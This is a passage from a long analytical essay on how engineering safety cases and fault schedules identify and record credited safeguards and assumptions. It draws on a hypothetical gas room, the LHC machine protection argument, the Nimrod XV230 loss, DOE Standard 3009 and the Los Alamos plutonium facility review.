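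*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has the team gather evidence for and against each defeater (a specific doubt about the argument). The team can drop a doubt that proves unfounded, but if the doubt is sound, they have to change the argument or the system, or openly accept the doubt as residual. The safety case is incomplete until the team has settled every defeater in one of these ways.

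Goal 6 in the gas room fails the deductive test because people in a separate room can still breathe gas. To complete the step, the owner has to add a claim that gas has no route from the room to the office. This is better than an assumption because the owner has to find evidence for the claim.

But the new claim doesn't mention the wall either. The owner could support it with a smoke test that found no leaks, and the argument would be sound until the electrician's work breached the wall. A complete argument must include the claim that the gas is contained, but it need not identify what contains it. A fault schedule is better in this respect because it has a column for named safeguards.

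SCSC is less strict about logic than Bloomfield and Rushby. It describes safety arguments as generally inductive and warns reviewers against seeking a deductive argument they can never attain. In its example, a driver doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone adds that the road is private. Another exception of this kind is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that the author should then have claimed that the road was public, and shown it. Their rule doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it moves it from the reasoning into a claim that somebody has to support and a reviewer can check.

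### The Large Hadron Collider

Goodenough and his colleagues introduced eliminative argumentation with three artificial examples of about 30 boxes each. A much larger argument covers the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre ring where the European laboratory CERN collides particle beams. The beams carry enough energy to damage the machine badly if they stray. Engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety firm, built the argument with university researchers and made it public. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes this work. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (2025), Viger, Joyce and colleagues then assessed whether the effort was worthwhile.

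About 4,000 monitors watch for escaping particles. If they detect too many, an interlock system signals a set of magnets to steer the beams out of the ring and into a block of graphite. All this has to happen within 400 microseconds. The longest times that Viger and colleagues give are 80 microseconds to detect the loss, 120 to process and pass on the signal and 178 to extract the beams, for a total of 378 and a margin of 22. As with the technicians' escape, the requirement on each part makes sense only when considered with the others.

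The argument has 506 boxes in the later count, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters, 70 pieces of evidence, 26 context notes and one assumption. It took about 92 working days, including time the team spent learning how the system worked. One claim is that the interlock passes on the order to remove the beams in under 100 microseconds. A defeater for that claim is that something might damage the line that carries the order. The answer to this defeater is that the line carries a steady signal while all is well, so a break in the line stops the signal and has the same effect as the order.

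The team worked from public documents and found ten doubts that those documents did not cover in detail. CERN's experts confirmed that all ten were relevant. Millet and colleagues call them "unmitigated risks". Viger and colleagues are rightly more careful, because CERN may have dealt with some of them in papers that the team never saw. The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the team had missed or dismissed. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 94% of the relevant doubts, but this figure leaves out any that neither the team nor the experts thought of.

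Of the findings, the links between branches bear most directly on unlisted safeguards. The team had divided the tree by subsystem, with one engineer to each. In joint reviews, they found six places where one branch depended on something in another, all underneath defeaters. For example, the absorbers that protect the machine during beam removal can take a beam of normal density, but they don't control the density. The beam monitors, which belong to a different branch, check for abnormal density. An engineer could have written a convincing argument about the absorbers alone and left out the monitors they rely on.

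This is good evidence that asking for doubts helps a team find such dependencies, but it doesn't show that a list would have missed them. Viger and colleagues did not compare their method with any other, and engineers filling in a fault schedule might have asked the same questions about the absorbers. The firm that supplied most of the team also makes the software they used.

### Getting a list out of a tree

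Engineers at Critical Systems Labs consider an argument with 506 boxes medium-sized, but that is far too long for a maintenance crew to read before a job. Software can collapse branches and search for words. Millet and colleagues found these functions more useful as the argument grew, but they mostly help people who already know what they are looking for.

Supporters of structured arguments can give a better reply: a computer can extract the list from the argument. If the author tags each claim that a safeguard works, a program can print those claims with the goals they support, so that every entry comes with its reason. In the machine-readable version of GSN, SCSC treats an assumption as a claim labelled "assumed", so a supervisor could also print all the assumptions and ask who is responsible for keeping each one true.

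One project can produce both an argument tree and a table. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) wrote the upper part of an argument for an unmanned aircraft by hand and generated the lower part automatically from mathematical proofs about the aircraft's software. They also measured how much the argument covered and compiled a table for tracing requirements. To produce a table of credited safeguards, the program would also need a way to identify them.

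Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has no symbol for a safeguard. In the collider argument, the case that the graphite block won't overheat relies partly on a protocol that prevents an experiment from starting while the block may be too hot. This safeguard appears in an evidence box, and the block's maximum heat loads are in a context note. A program that collected only claims would probably list the claim that the block has to cool down but omit the protocol.

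The program would also have trouble distinguishing credited safeguards from uncredited ones. Hawkins and colleagues complain that authors include material "just in case". If the workshop owner added a goal about the fan under Goal 2 for this reason, its arrow would look the same as the alarm's, and the program would list the fan as something the technicians' lives depend on. The author has to record which safeguards are credited, because the shape of the tree doesn't show it.

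Other details, such as the test intervals and substitute measures in Jefferson Lab's register, are unlikely to be in the tree at all. Someone who knows how the plant runs would have to add them to the extracted list by hand. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) observe in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that much of the guidance on safety arguments concentrates on the design stage, so there has been less help with such details.

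The wall would be missing too, because the owner never wrote it down. But the program would list "the gas stays in the room" as an assumption, and an electrician who read that might wonder what keeps the gas there before drilling.

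## The case against trusting written lists and safety cases

People who write a safety case usually set out to show that the system is safe, whether they draw up a list or a tree. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, is the best-known critic of this practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that regulators differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and in the evidence they ask for. According to Hawkins, who develops safety case methods himself, one of her main complaints is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. She also objects to engineers assembling the safety argument only after they have finished the design.

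The owner of the gas room could make this mistake without being dishonest. He wants to show that a leak won't hurt anyone, so he gathers evidence that the technicians can get out in time. The evidence is genuine, but it gives him no reason to inspect the wall. A determined author can find some evidence that almost any system is safe, even a dangerous one. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an untainted safety case.

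One response is eliminative argumentation, which makes authors argue against their own claims. But they still start with a claim they hope to confirm, whereas Leveson would have them start with the possible harm.

### Working back from the harm

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control, where a controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then work out the constraints, which are the conditions that must hold to prevent them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. Thomas (2024), who teaches the method at MIT, gives the example of a spacecraft computer that wrongly registers a landing and disables the thrusters in mid-air, which would have been the right command on the ground.

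Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to a loss.

For the gas room, the loss is that someone in the building is poisoned. The hazards are that technicians are still in the room when the gas reaches a dangerous level, and that gas gets into the air the office staff breathe. Before naming any safeguards, the analyst turns the second hazard into a constraint that gas must not enter the office.

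Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The alarm signals the technicians to leave, and the technicians open and close the valve. The owner decides how many cylinders to order and who may do building work. The diagram also includes feedback, such as the sensor's reading, the delivery notes and any inspection of the room.

The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four ways, and the table shows them for the alarm and for the owner's control of building work.

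| How the action could be unsafe | Leak alarm | Owner's control of building work |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | It stays silent during a leak | He never orders the electrician to seal the hole |
| Someone or something takes a harmful action | It sounds so often without a leak that technicians ignore it | He lets the electrician cut the wall with a cylinder in the room |
| The timing is wrong | It sounds more than three minutes into a leak, leaving less than a minute to get out | He has the hole sealed a week after the cylinder comes back |
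| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops while gas remains, and the technicians go back in | He leaves a drilling permit open after the job is finished |

In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons why someone would do these things. The owner might think of the wall as part of the building, not as protection against gas, and so let the electrician cut it. STPA calls his understanding of the system a process model, and in this case it is wrong and no inspection corrects it. Or the owner might understand what the wall is for, but the landlord hires the electrician without telling him. The analyst can then write requirements that cover both cases: nobody may open the wall while a cylinder is in the room, the landlord must ask before ordering work, and someone must check the wall before gas returns.

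A fault schedule can also lead the analyst to the wall, but the analyst has to start with something breaking, such as a gas hose. With STPA, the analyst can find the danger in an ordinary decision made when nothing is leaking. Thomas (2020) also includes flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the problems STPA can help anticipate.

STPA still depends on what the analyst puts in the drawing. If nobody thinks of building work as something the owner controls, the analysis misses everything in the right-hand column of the table. STPA also produces constraints that somebody has to write down and keep true, so it is a better alternative to current ways of finding safeguards than to current ways of recording them. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, uses STPA together with GSN, the tree notation that STPA's supporters often criticise.

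### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, shortly after taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft. It exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment the crew could not reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

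The bay contained part of the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart engines in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, escaped through a valve further forward, run back along the outside of the fuselage and got in again through joints and seals. The second most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling.

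The UK's regulator of military flying, the Military Aviation Authority, concludes from this in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that there was at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed. The valve released fuel as designed, and the duct was meant to be hot. The danger came from their positions, and Leveson designed STPA to find this kind of interaction.

Work on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave says that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, took part in the work, and that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

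BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". According to the review's executive summary, the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct (H73) was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable", although Haddon-Cave found that it plainly was not.

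Other hazards looked safer than they were because the authors had described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority gives these examples:

| What the authors claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression reduced the fire risk in the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
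| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

Haddon-Cave describes the fire protection slightly differently, saying that the safety case did not address the absence of a suppression system. The two accounts are compatible, since authors who believed there was a system would have had no reason to discuss its absence.

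A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, while the safety case was being prepared. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a warning. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that with proper skill and care they would have found and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would not have been lost. He criticised all three organisations, as well as years of spending cuts and reorganisation that had distracted the ministry from keeping its aircraft safe.

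He still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, but to write them in-house and give frontline operators and maintainers a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document covering its whole life, backed by a single risk register. He also proposed the name "Risk Case" because he wanted people to manage risks rather than assume safety. The new definition would require only "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

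### Whether a list of credited safeguards would have helped

If the ministry had run a register like Jefferson Lab's, it would arguably have exposed these faults. An entry for the fire suppression system in the No. 7 bay would have needed a test and a date, and whoever went to the aircraft to do the test would have found no system there. Crews would have objected immediately to an entry that limited the duct to engine starts, because they relied on it for air conditioning. The maintainers would have reported the gaps in the insulation. All of this requires only a person who knows the aircraft and has to sign each entry, not a clever analyst.

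However, the Nimrod already had a list of hazards. H73 was on it, with a status that should have alarmed any reader, and the people responsible did not act on it. The missing fire protection had also been recorded. The same people, working from the same old documents, could have repeated their mistake in a register, and the inspection could have been no more than a check that the equipment appeared on a drawing. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the complete safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. A register on that terminal would have been of little use to a mechanic at Kinloss.

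The overflow is a harder case still, because nobody preparing the safety case had identified the route from the valve to the bay, although people had seen fuel escape from the valve in service. A fault schedule would have had no row for it, and there would have been no reason to credit any safeguard against it.

The list would more plausibly have helped to correct the false claims than to find the missing hazard. Physical checks would probably have revealed that the bay had no fire protection, and that discovery might have led someone to reopen H73. But the benefit would have come from the checks, and a list without them would only have added to the ministry's paperwork.

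### Neglected safeguards and paper safeguards

Even an accurate list could make people careless about everything that isn't on it. If the workshop owner has money for one repair, he will mend the credited alarm before the uncredited fan, and he may keep putting off the fan until it stops working. Laboratories that keep their credited sets small intend some of this prioritization, but people may gradually come to treat the less important safeguards as unimportant.

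There is little direct evidence for this. The Military Aviation Authority says the false claim of fire protection on the Nimrod could have discouraged people from thinking harder about the fire. It also warns reviewers that it is easy to consider only what is already written down. These are reasons to expect neglect, but they don't measure how often it happens. Haddon-Cave also complained of the opposite problem, that many military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Listing everything as critical would therefore be a poor remedy. The lighter checks that SLAC gives its uncredited safeguards are more sensible.

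The Nimrod case is much stronger evidence that a listed safeguard may exist only on paper. An auditor who only checks documents against other documents can miss this. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Argument diagrams can hide the problem too. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped establish the tree notation for safety arguments, warns about diagrams in which an author claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cites the hazard log as evidence. When BAE Systems handed over its work on the Nimrod, anyone who checked the log would have found 40% of the hazards still open. Haddon-Cave, who has seen diagrams yards long, says that people find false comfort in complexity.

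### What the defenders say, and what the evidence supports

Haddon-Cave's own answer is that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. The UK armed forces kept them. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* requires one for every aircraft on the military register, because a simple risk assessment can't show how the risks of a complex system combine. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the method works only if busy people will use it properly.

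Supporters of safety cases also dispute parts of Leveson's critique. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves serious consideration. In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson says she did not substantiate a bold statement that many readers saw as damaging to offshore safety cases, and that published North Sea data don't support it. He finds the paper useful as a reminder of the limits of safety cases, but doesn't think it shows they are ineffective.

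Another reply is that other ways of approving a system should be open to the same bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae describes Leveson's concern that regulators will adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of opposing them. Peter Ladkin replies by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't have this problem "in spades". A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both approaches, and sees no systematic bias among the assessors. These impressions from experienced people cast doubt on the idea that safety cases are unusually prone to bias, but assessors who share a bias are unlikely to notice it.

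Supporters most often cite the North Sea as evidence that safety cases save lives. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents used to recur there and have ceased since the safety case regime began. That is encouraging, but much else changed after Piper Alpha. A different regulator took over offshore safety, and operators had to fit emergency valves to their pipelines. Major accidents are also rare, so a period without one is hard to interpret. Britain's railways already had safety cases in 1999, when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people.

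A regime's success may also depend on the people who enforce it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports a published criticism that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture. If that criticism is right, a country that copied the North Sea's documents might not get the same results.

Habli and colleagues observe that nobody has settled whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Engineers also have little compelling evidence that the software standards used in civil aviation are effective overall, so safety cases are not unusual in this respect. A fairer test would give several teams the same design with known flaws, have only some of them write a safety case, and count the flaws each team found. The Large Hadron Collider study made no such comparison.

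## How analysts tell a safeguard from an assumption

In the gas room, the one-cylinder rule is an initial condition. If the owner had called it a safeguard, he would have had to say who enforces it and how anyone would notice a second cylinder. An author can always shorten the list of safeguards by moving awkward items into the assumptions. The US government has tried to prevent this at its nuclear sites with written rules on what an analyst may assume.

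The rules are in the Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (Standard 3009, 2014). It covers non-reactor plants that handle radioactive material, such as plutonium laboratories and waste stores. The contractor that runs the plant writes a safety analysis, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case, and the department approves it. Contractors can ask to use another method, but those that choose Standard 3009 must follow every applicable instruction containing the word "shall".

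### The accident without its safeguards

The analyst first works out what an accident would do if the safeguards didn't work. This step, called the unmitigated analysis, shows how much protection the plant needs, before anyone decides what will provide it. An analyst who counted on sprinklers from the start would calculate a small fire and a small radiation dose, and might conclude that the plant didn't need them.

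To estimate how much radioactive material people outside could breathe in, the analyst multiplies five numbers:

Release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

The material at risk is the quantity that the accident could affect, and the damage ratio is the share of it that the accident does affect. The airborne release fraction is the share of the affected material that gets into the air, and the respirable fraction is the share of those airborne particles small enough to breathe in. The leak path factor is the share of these smaller particles that escapes from the building.

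Suppose a fire affects a kilogram of powder, a thousandth of it becomes airborne, and half of those particles are small enough to inhale. That leaves half a gram, all of which escapes the building if the leak path factor is 1. A factor of 0.05 lets out only 0.025 grams, so this one assumption about the building cuts the calculated release by 95%. The unmitigated analysis must use a factor of 1, as if the walls, doors and filters held nothing back.

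The analyst generally takes the likelihood of the accident to be that of the first event in the chain, with no allowance for safeguards that might stop the later events. If an earthquake could start a fire, the analyst treats the fire as being as likely as the earthquake. If the cause is human error, the analyst normally assumes that the error happens more than once a century, unless there is a good reason to think otherwise.

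### What an analyst may assume

Nobody can analyse a plant with everything taken away. Without floors, containers or separate rooms, all the material might as well be in a heap outside, which DOE calls a "parking lot scenario" in its published answers to questions about the standard. Analysts therefore need some initial conditions. Standard 3009 sorts the candidates like this:

| Feature of the plant | Can the unmitigated analysis rely on it? |
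|---|---|
| Passive feature that the accident doesn't touch, such as a neighbouring tank | Yes |
| Passive feature that the accident does touch, such as a dropped container | Yes, if an assessment shows that it survives |
| Limit on the amount of hazardous material | Yes, if a binding rule enforces it |
| Active equipment, such as sprinklers or powered ventilation | No |
| Filters and other passive barriers that reduce what leaks out | No |
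| An operator stepping in to stop the accident | No |
| Most other rules and programmes, such as limits on combustible material | No |

A passive feature only has to be there, while a sprinkler has to react to heat, open and have a water supply. This difference explains most of the table, but not why a limit on plutonium is acceptable and a limit on waste paper is not, since a tired or hurried worker can break either one.

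DOE excludes combustible limits because they would bypass the choice of safeguards. If the analyst assumes a room contains almost nothing that burns, every fire in it is small, and nobody has to compare the limit with sprinklers or fireproof walls. In an answer added in April 2026, DOE says such a limit isn't inherent to the facility and may skew the results, but that non-combustible construction is acceptable because it is part of the room.

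However, a limit on plutonium has a similar effect. With less material at risk, the dose falls and the plant may need fewer safeguards. DOE accepts this because its first priority is to have less hazardous material in the building. The standard calls these limits "a special case" that the department has historically allowed. The exception is sensible because removing plutonium makes every kind of accident smaller, while removing paper helps only with fires. But it is a policy decision and does not follow from the difference between passive and active features.

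Many facilities have yet to adopt these rules. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024), an independent agency that oversees the department's nuclear weapons sites, surveyed about 60 of the more hazardous facilities with a long-term future. Only four had approved analyses that followed the 2014 standard. Most facilities still used its 1994 predecessor, which the department had written as guidance.

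In one of the Board's examples, gas built up in four waste drums at Idaho National Laboratory in April 2018 and blew off their lids while nobody was in the building. The Board's staff later found that the safety analysis for a waste treatment project on the same site assumed, in its unmitigated analysis of exploding drums, that nearby workers would leave within 15 minutes. Under the 2014 standard, the analyst would have to assume that the workers stayed, calculate a higher dose, and perhaps add safeguards.

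### The dropped container and the soft floor

The contractor must record its assumptions and protect each one at a level "commensurate with" its importance. Standard 3009 gives the example of a container that falls during handling.

If an assessment shows that the fall won't break the container, the analyst assumes that the contents stay inside. The analyst has no reason to calculate what would happen with a weaker container that the plant doesn't use. But the result then depends on the plant continuing to use this type. If the container's design is what prevents serious harm, the contractor may have to classify the container as safety equipment, and a buyer who finds a cheaper one will then have to ask before ordering it.

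In the other version, a permanently installed resilient floor cushions the fall. The analyst may again take the plant as it is, because a calculation for a hard floor wouldn't match the actual room. But the soft floor may now be the only thing preventing a release, and a builder would see only an ordinary floor, so it too may need classifying.

An analyst can decide by imagining that the feature fails. If the container would also survive a fall onto bare concrete, the soft floor adds nothing to this argument and a builder can replace it. If the container would break but holds only a trace of material, the floor matters a little. If it would break and release enough to kill someone, the floor needs the same protection as any other essential safety equipment. The words "permanently installed" also matter, because workers could forget a mat that they have to put down before each lift. An analyst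 would presumably have to treat such a mat as a procedure and leave it out.

A feature can therefore be both an assumption and a safeguard. The analyst assumes the floor to describe the accident, and the contractor lists it as a safeguard because that description depends on the floor.

The workshop wall would end up on the list in the same way. Since the wall limits what leaks out of the room, the owner might have to ignore it in the unmitigated analysis. Gas would then reach the office, and he would have to credit something with stopping it. He could instead treat the wall as part of the building's layout, which can be an initial condition. The wall would still need an entry, because any passive feature that prevents serious consequences must be classified. It doesn't much matter which reading is correct, as long as the owner notices that he is relying on the wall.

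### The three classes and the 25 rem guideline

Once the analyst knows what the accident would do without safeguards, the contractor chooses safeguards and classifies each one. Passive equipment is the first choice and rules are the last. A rule that does the job of classified equipment is called a "specific administrative control" and has equivalent status.

| Class | When the contractor uses it |
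|---|---|
| Safety class | The unmitigated accident would give someone at the site boundary more than 25 rem |
| Safety significant | It would give a worker 100 metres away at least 100 rem, kill or seriously injure someone in the plant, or expose people to dangerous levels of chemicals; or the safeguard makes a major contribution to defence in depth |
| Other hazard controls | The safeguard helps, but meets neither test |

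A dose of 25 rem triggers the requirement for safety class controls, the strongest class of safeguard. It is five times the yearly limit for a radiation worker, and includes what the inhaled material would deliver over the next 50 years. The department stresses that 25 rem is not a safety limit, because nobody is supposed to receive that dose. Between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider safety class controls and explain its decision either way.

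Some old plants can't keep the dose below 25 rem even with their safeguards working. The contractor must then describe any available safeguards it chose not to credit and explain why. This is useful because most safety documents don't explain why a safeguard is missing from the credited list.

"Other hazard controls" are the uncredited safeguards. They appear in the table of hazards, and staff look after them under general maintenance programmes, but the contractor doesn't have to document an evaluation showing that they are adequate. DOE said in June 2026 that the contractor doesn't have to classify any safeguard as safety significant if the estimated dose to a worker 100 metres away is at least 25 rem but less than 100. The analyst would list the safeguards, usually without classifying them. As the dose gets close to 100 rem, DOE recommends looking further at the uncertainties and at whether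 there are enough layers of protection.

The recommendation matters because the estimate depends on the initial conditions. In the five-number formula, the release rises in proportion to the material at risk. For example, an accident might give the worker 95 rem and have only one safeguard, which is listed but not classified. If the plant raises its inventory limit by a tenth, the dose becomes 104.5 rem, and that safeguard or another one has to be classified as safety significant. A reader who sees only the safeguard's class wouldn't know how close the dose was to the threshold.

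Another June 2026 answer concerns an assumption that can be carried unnoticed from one document into another. A contractor may leave out material in certified shipping containers when it decides how hazardous a whole facility is. DOE says the accident analysis can leave out the same material only if the contractor shows that the containers would survive the accident in question.

### A safeguard hidden in the frequency

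Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects analysts to follow a similar rule about consequences. In the main analysis of an accident, they may not count on help from ordinary operating equipment. They should assume that the equipment either stays in the state it was in before the fault or works normally, whichever makes the accident worse. They may count passive features, such as thick concrete walls, even when working out the unmitigated consequences, if the fault doesn't affect those features. Inspectors should check that the safety case identifies these features clearly and justifies them.

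However, the same ordinary equipment may lower the estimated frequency of the fault, as may procedures and inspections, provided that the fault would not disable them. This is reasonable in itself. A plant with better maintenance and more alarms really should have fewer faults. The trouble is that the frequency also helps to decide how many safeguards the plant needs:

| Estimated frequency of a serious fault | What the regulator typically expects |
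|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | A highly reliable set of safeguards, and a second set that works differently |
| Between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 years | One highly reliable set |
| Less than about once in 100,000 years | The main analysis may leave the fault out |

A crane might be expected to drop a load of nuclear fuel once in 200 years. If a supervisor checks the hook before each lift and catches nine out of ten defects, the estimate falls to once in 2,000 years. That moves the fault into the second row, where the operator needs only one set of safeguards instead of two. The fault schedule then gives the frequency as "once in 2,000 years" and lists the one remaining set, but not the supervisor's check.

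Years later, a manager abolishes the supervisor's check to save money. Nobody had listed the check as a safeguard, so the manager can't tell from the schedule that it matters. Drops now happen once in 200 years, and the plant lacks a set of safeguards that it should have had. The supervisor's check had been making up for their absence.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors several ways to catch this. They should accept only modest claims for equipment with a low safety classification, and be cautious when an operator uses several such items to avoid the main analysis. They should be able to trace each frequency in the fault schedule back to its source. If an estimate assumes a certain number of lifts a year, the operator should state that number clearly in the safety case so that someone can monitor it. An operator shouldn't split a fault into smaller ones to make each look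 rare, because five similar faults that each happen once in 3,000 years amount to one fault every 600 years.

These precautions depend on an inspector tracing each frequency back to its source, and inspectors only look at a sample. A fault schedule can cite those sources, but it doesn't have to. It would be safer to require a column naming what each frequency depends on, such as "hook check before every lift".

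Operators sometimes reduce a frequency without citing a safeguard, by arguing that the fault does harm only if something else is true at the time. The regulator calls this a "conditioning factor". For example, the crane's load might break only if it lands on a steel kerb that takes up a tenth of the floor, so the operator divides the frequency by ten. If a mechanical stop keeps the crane away from the kerb, the stop is a safeguard and belongs in the schedule, but if the crane can go anywhere, the operator is relying on where the load happens to fall.

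The regulator tells inspectors to challenge an operator who relies on good fortune with no means of checking or controlling it. An inspector can point to the principle that analysts should start from the worst state the operating rules allow. Such reliance is also a practical problem because someone who moves a kerb, for example, or adds another one, has no way of knowing that the safety case depended on the kerb's original position.

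An accident at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows how an operator can keep relying on an assumption that depends on luck, even after events have contradicted it. Operators there accidentally released radioactive tritium gas through a stack, and the ventilation system drew some of it back into the building. The contractor decided that this did not reveal a possible gap in its safety analysis, because the weather that day did not match the middling conditions the analysis assumed. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board pointed out that the 2014 standard does not allow analysts to dismiss an operating accident as implausible if it has already happened.

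American contractors have less to gain from hiding a safeguard in the frequency estimate. In the unmitigated analysis, the hook check couldn't lower the estimate, because analysts have to assume that preventive safeguards don't work. An accident that exceeds a dose threshold also normally needs classified safeguards, however unlikely the accident is. One gap remains, because analysts may use road accident statistics to argue that a vehicle crash followed by a fire is unlikely. Those statistics presumably reflect speed limits and fuel tank design, which may differ on a nuclear site.

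### The dispute over the Los Alamos plutonium facility

The Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In October 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wrote to the Energy Secretary that a new draft of the plant's safety analysis "depends on assumptions that cannot be technically verified and are sometimes non-conservative". *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), a staff report sent with the letter, gives the details.

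The argument is about the leak path factor. Most of the department's plants that calculate one rely on fans that pull air through filters, so the factor depends mainly on how well the filters work. At one Savannah River plant, a sand filter catches 99.89% of the airborne material, so the factor is 0.0011. At Los Alamos, the analysts rely on passive confinement, in which the building itself holds in most of the material, and they don't credit such fans with protecting the public. They calculate the leakage with a chain of computer models.

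The Board has objected to this approach for two decades. In a May 2005 letter, it called passive confinement at the plant an inadequate safety control. The department later promised a ventilation system that would work after an earthquake and meet the requirements for safety class equipment. It dropped that plan in 2022, saying the system would need far more extensive upgrades than those planned.

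In its draft, the laboratory counts on the sprinklers to cool a fire, so that less hot air pushes plutonium out of the room. For the first floor after a severe earthquake, the calculated leak path factors range from about 0.016 to 0.067. With the sprinklers and other safeguards, the dose to the public from a fire after an earthquake falls from 257 rem to about 7. This calculation is part of the mitigated analysis, which can take safeguards into account. The Board's staff accept that the department's rules allow this approach, but the rules still require the laboratory to protect the assumptions behind it.

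One of those assumptions is the amount of combustible material in each room. Engineers walked through the rooms and recorded groups of chairs, desks and other objects, and the models use the worst group in each room to calculate the size of the fire and when the sprinklers open. The draft contains no binding limit on combustibles, so someone could add furniture to a group, and the Board's staff had often found combustible rubbish in places where the laboratory didn't allow it. An earthquake could also set fire to several groups at once.

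The laboratory replied that it manages combustibles through a general safety programme. It had also calculated the effects of a fire with three times the expected fuel and found that the sprinklers would still work. Its analysts thought that tripling the fuel would depart so far from normal practice that no binding limit was necessary.

The calculation is good evidence that a few extra chairs wouldn't matter. It also supports having the limit, because the limit could be set so generously that staff would have to triple the normal load to break it, which should make it easy to follow. The department itself asked for closer checks on combustibles when it approved a separate plan to repackage heat-source plutonium, which is used in power sources. The Board notes that existing safeguards can't deal with the possible dose to the public from that work.

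Engineers normally regard emergency lights as a way to help workers get out, and don't formally credit them with any nuclear safety function. But the calculation at Los Alamos includes an assumption about how long people take to leave. If the lights fail in an earthquake, workers take longer to find the exits, the doors may stay open longer, and more plutonium can escape towards the public. After the Board's staff pointed this out, the laboratory began fitting the main escape routes with lights that can withstand a severe earthquake. More than half of the lights were in place by August 2025.

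Other assumptions are much harder to establish. Interior walls might fall in an earthquake and change how air moves. When the staff raised this and similar possibilities, the laboratory ran extra calculations and concluded that the building arrangement it had originally assumed was the more cautious one. It also pointed to other pessimistic assumptions, such as treating the plutonium as already airborne when the fire starts. The staff acknowledged these arguments but replied that many other arrangements were conceivable after an earthquake, some of them leakier. They also found that the laboratory had not calculated how errors might build up as one model fed into the next.

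The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's letter is harsher than its staff's conclusion. The staff judged that the overall strategy includes an adequate set of safeguards, but said that parts of the analysis were not cautious enough or not adequately justified. They reported that the department's field office had agreed to adopt almost half of their comments, and that the laboratory would revise its analysis of combustibles. The Board asked for yearly briefings on improvements to the plant, the first due by 10 October 2026.

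The Board has the better case on combustibles and lights, because the laboratory can turn both assumptions into listed safeguards at modest cost. Confinement is more difficult because an entry in a register cannot guarantee the position of every door and wall after an earthquake. The department has to either accept some uncertainty in the models or pay for ventilation that makes most of the assumptions about doors and walls unnecessary.

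## How much credit a listed safeguard deserves

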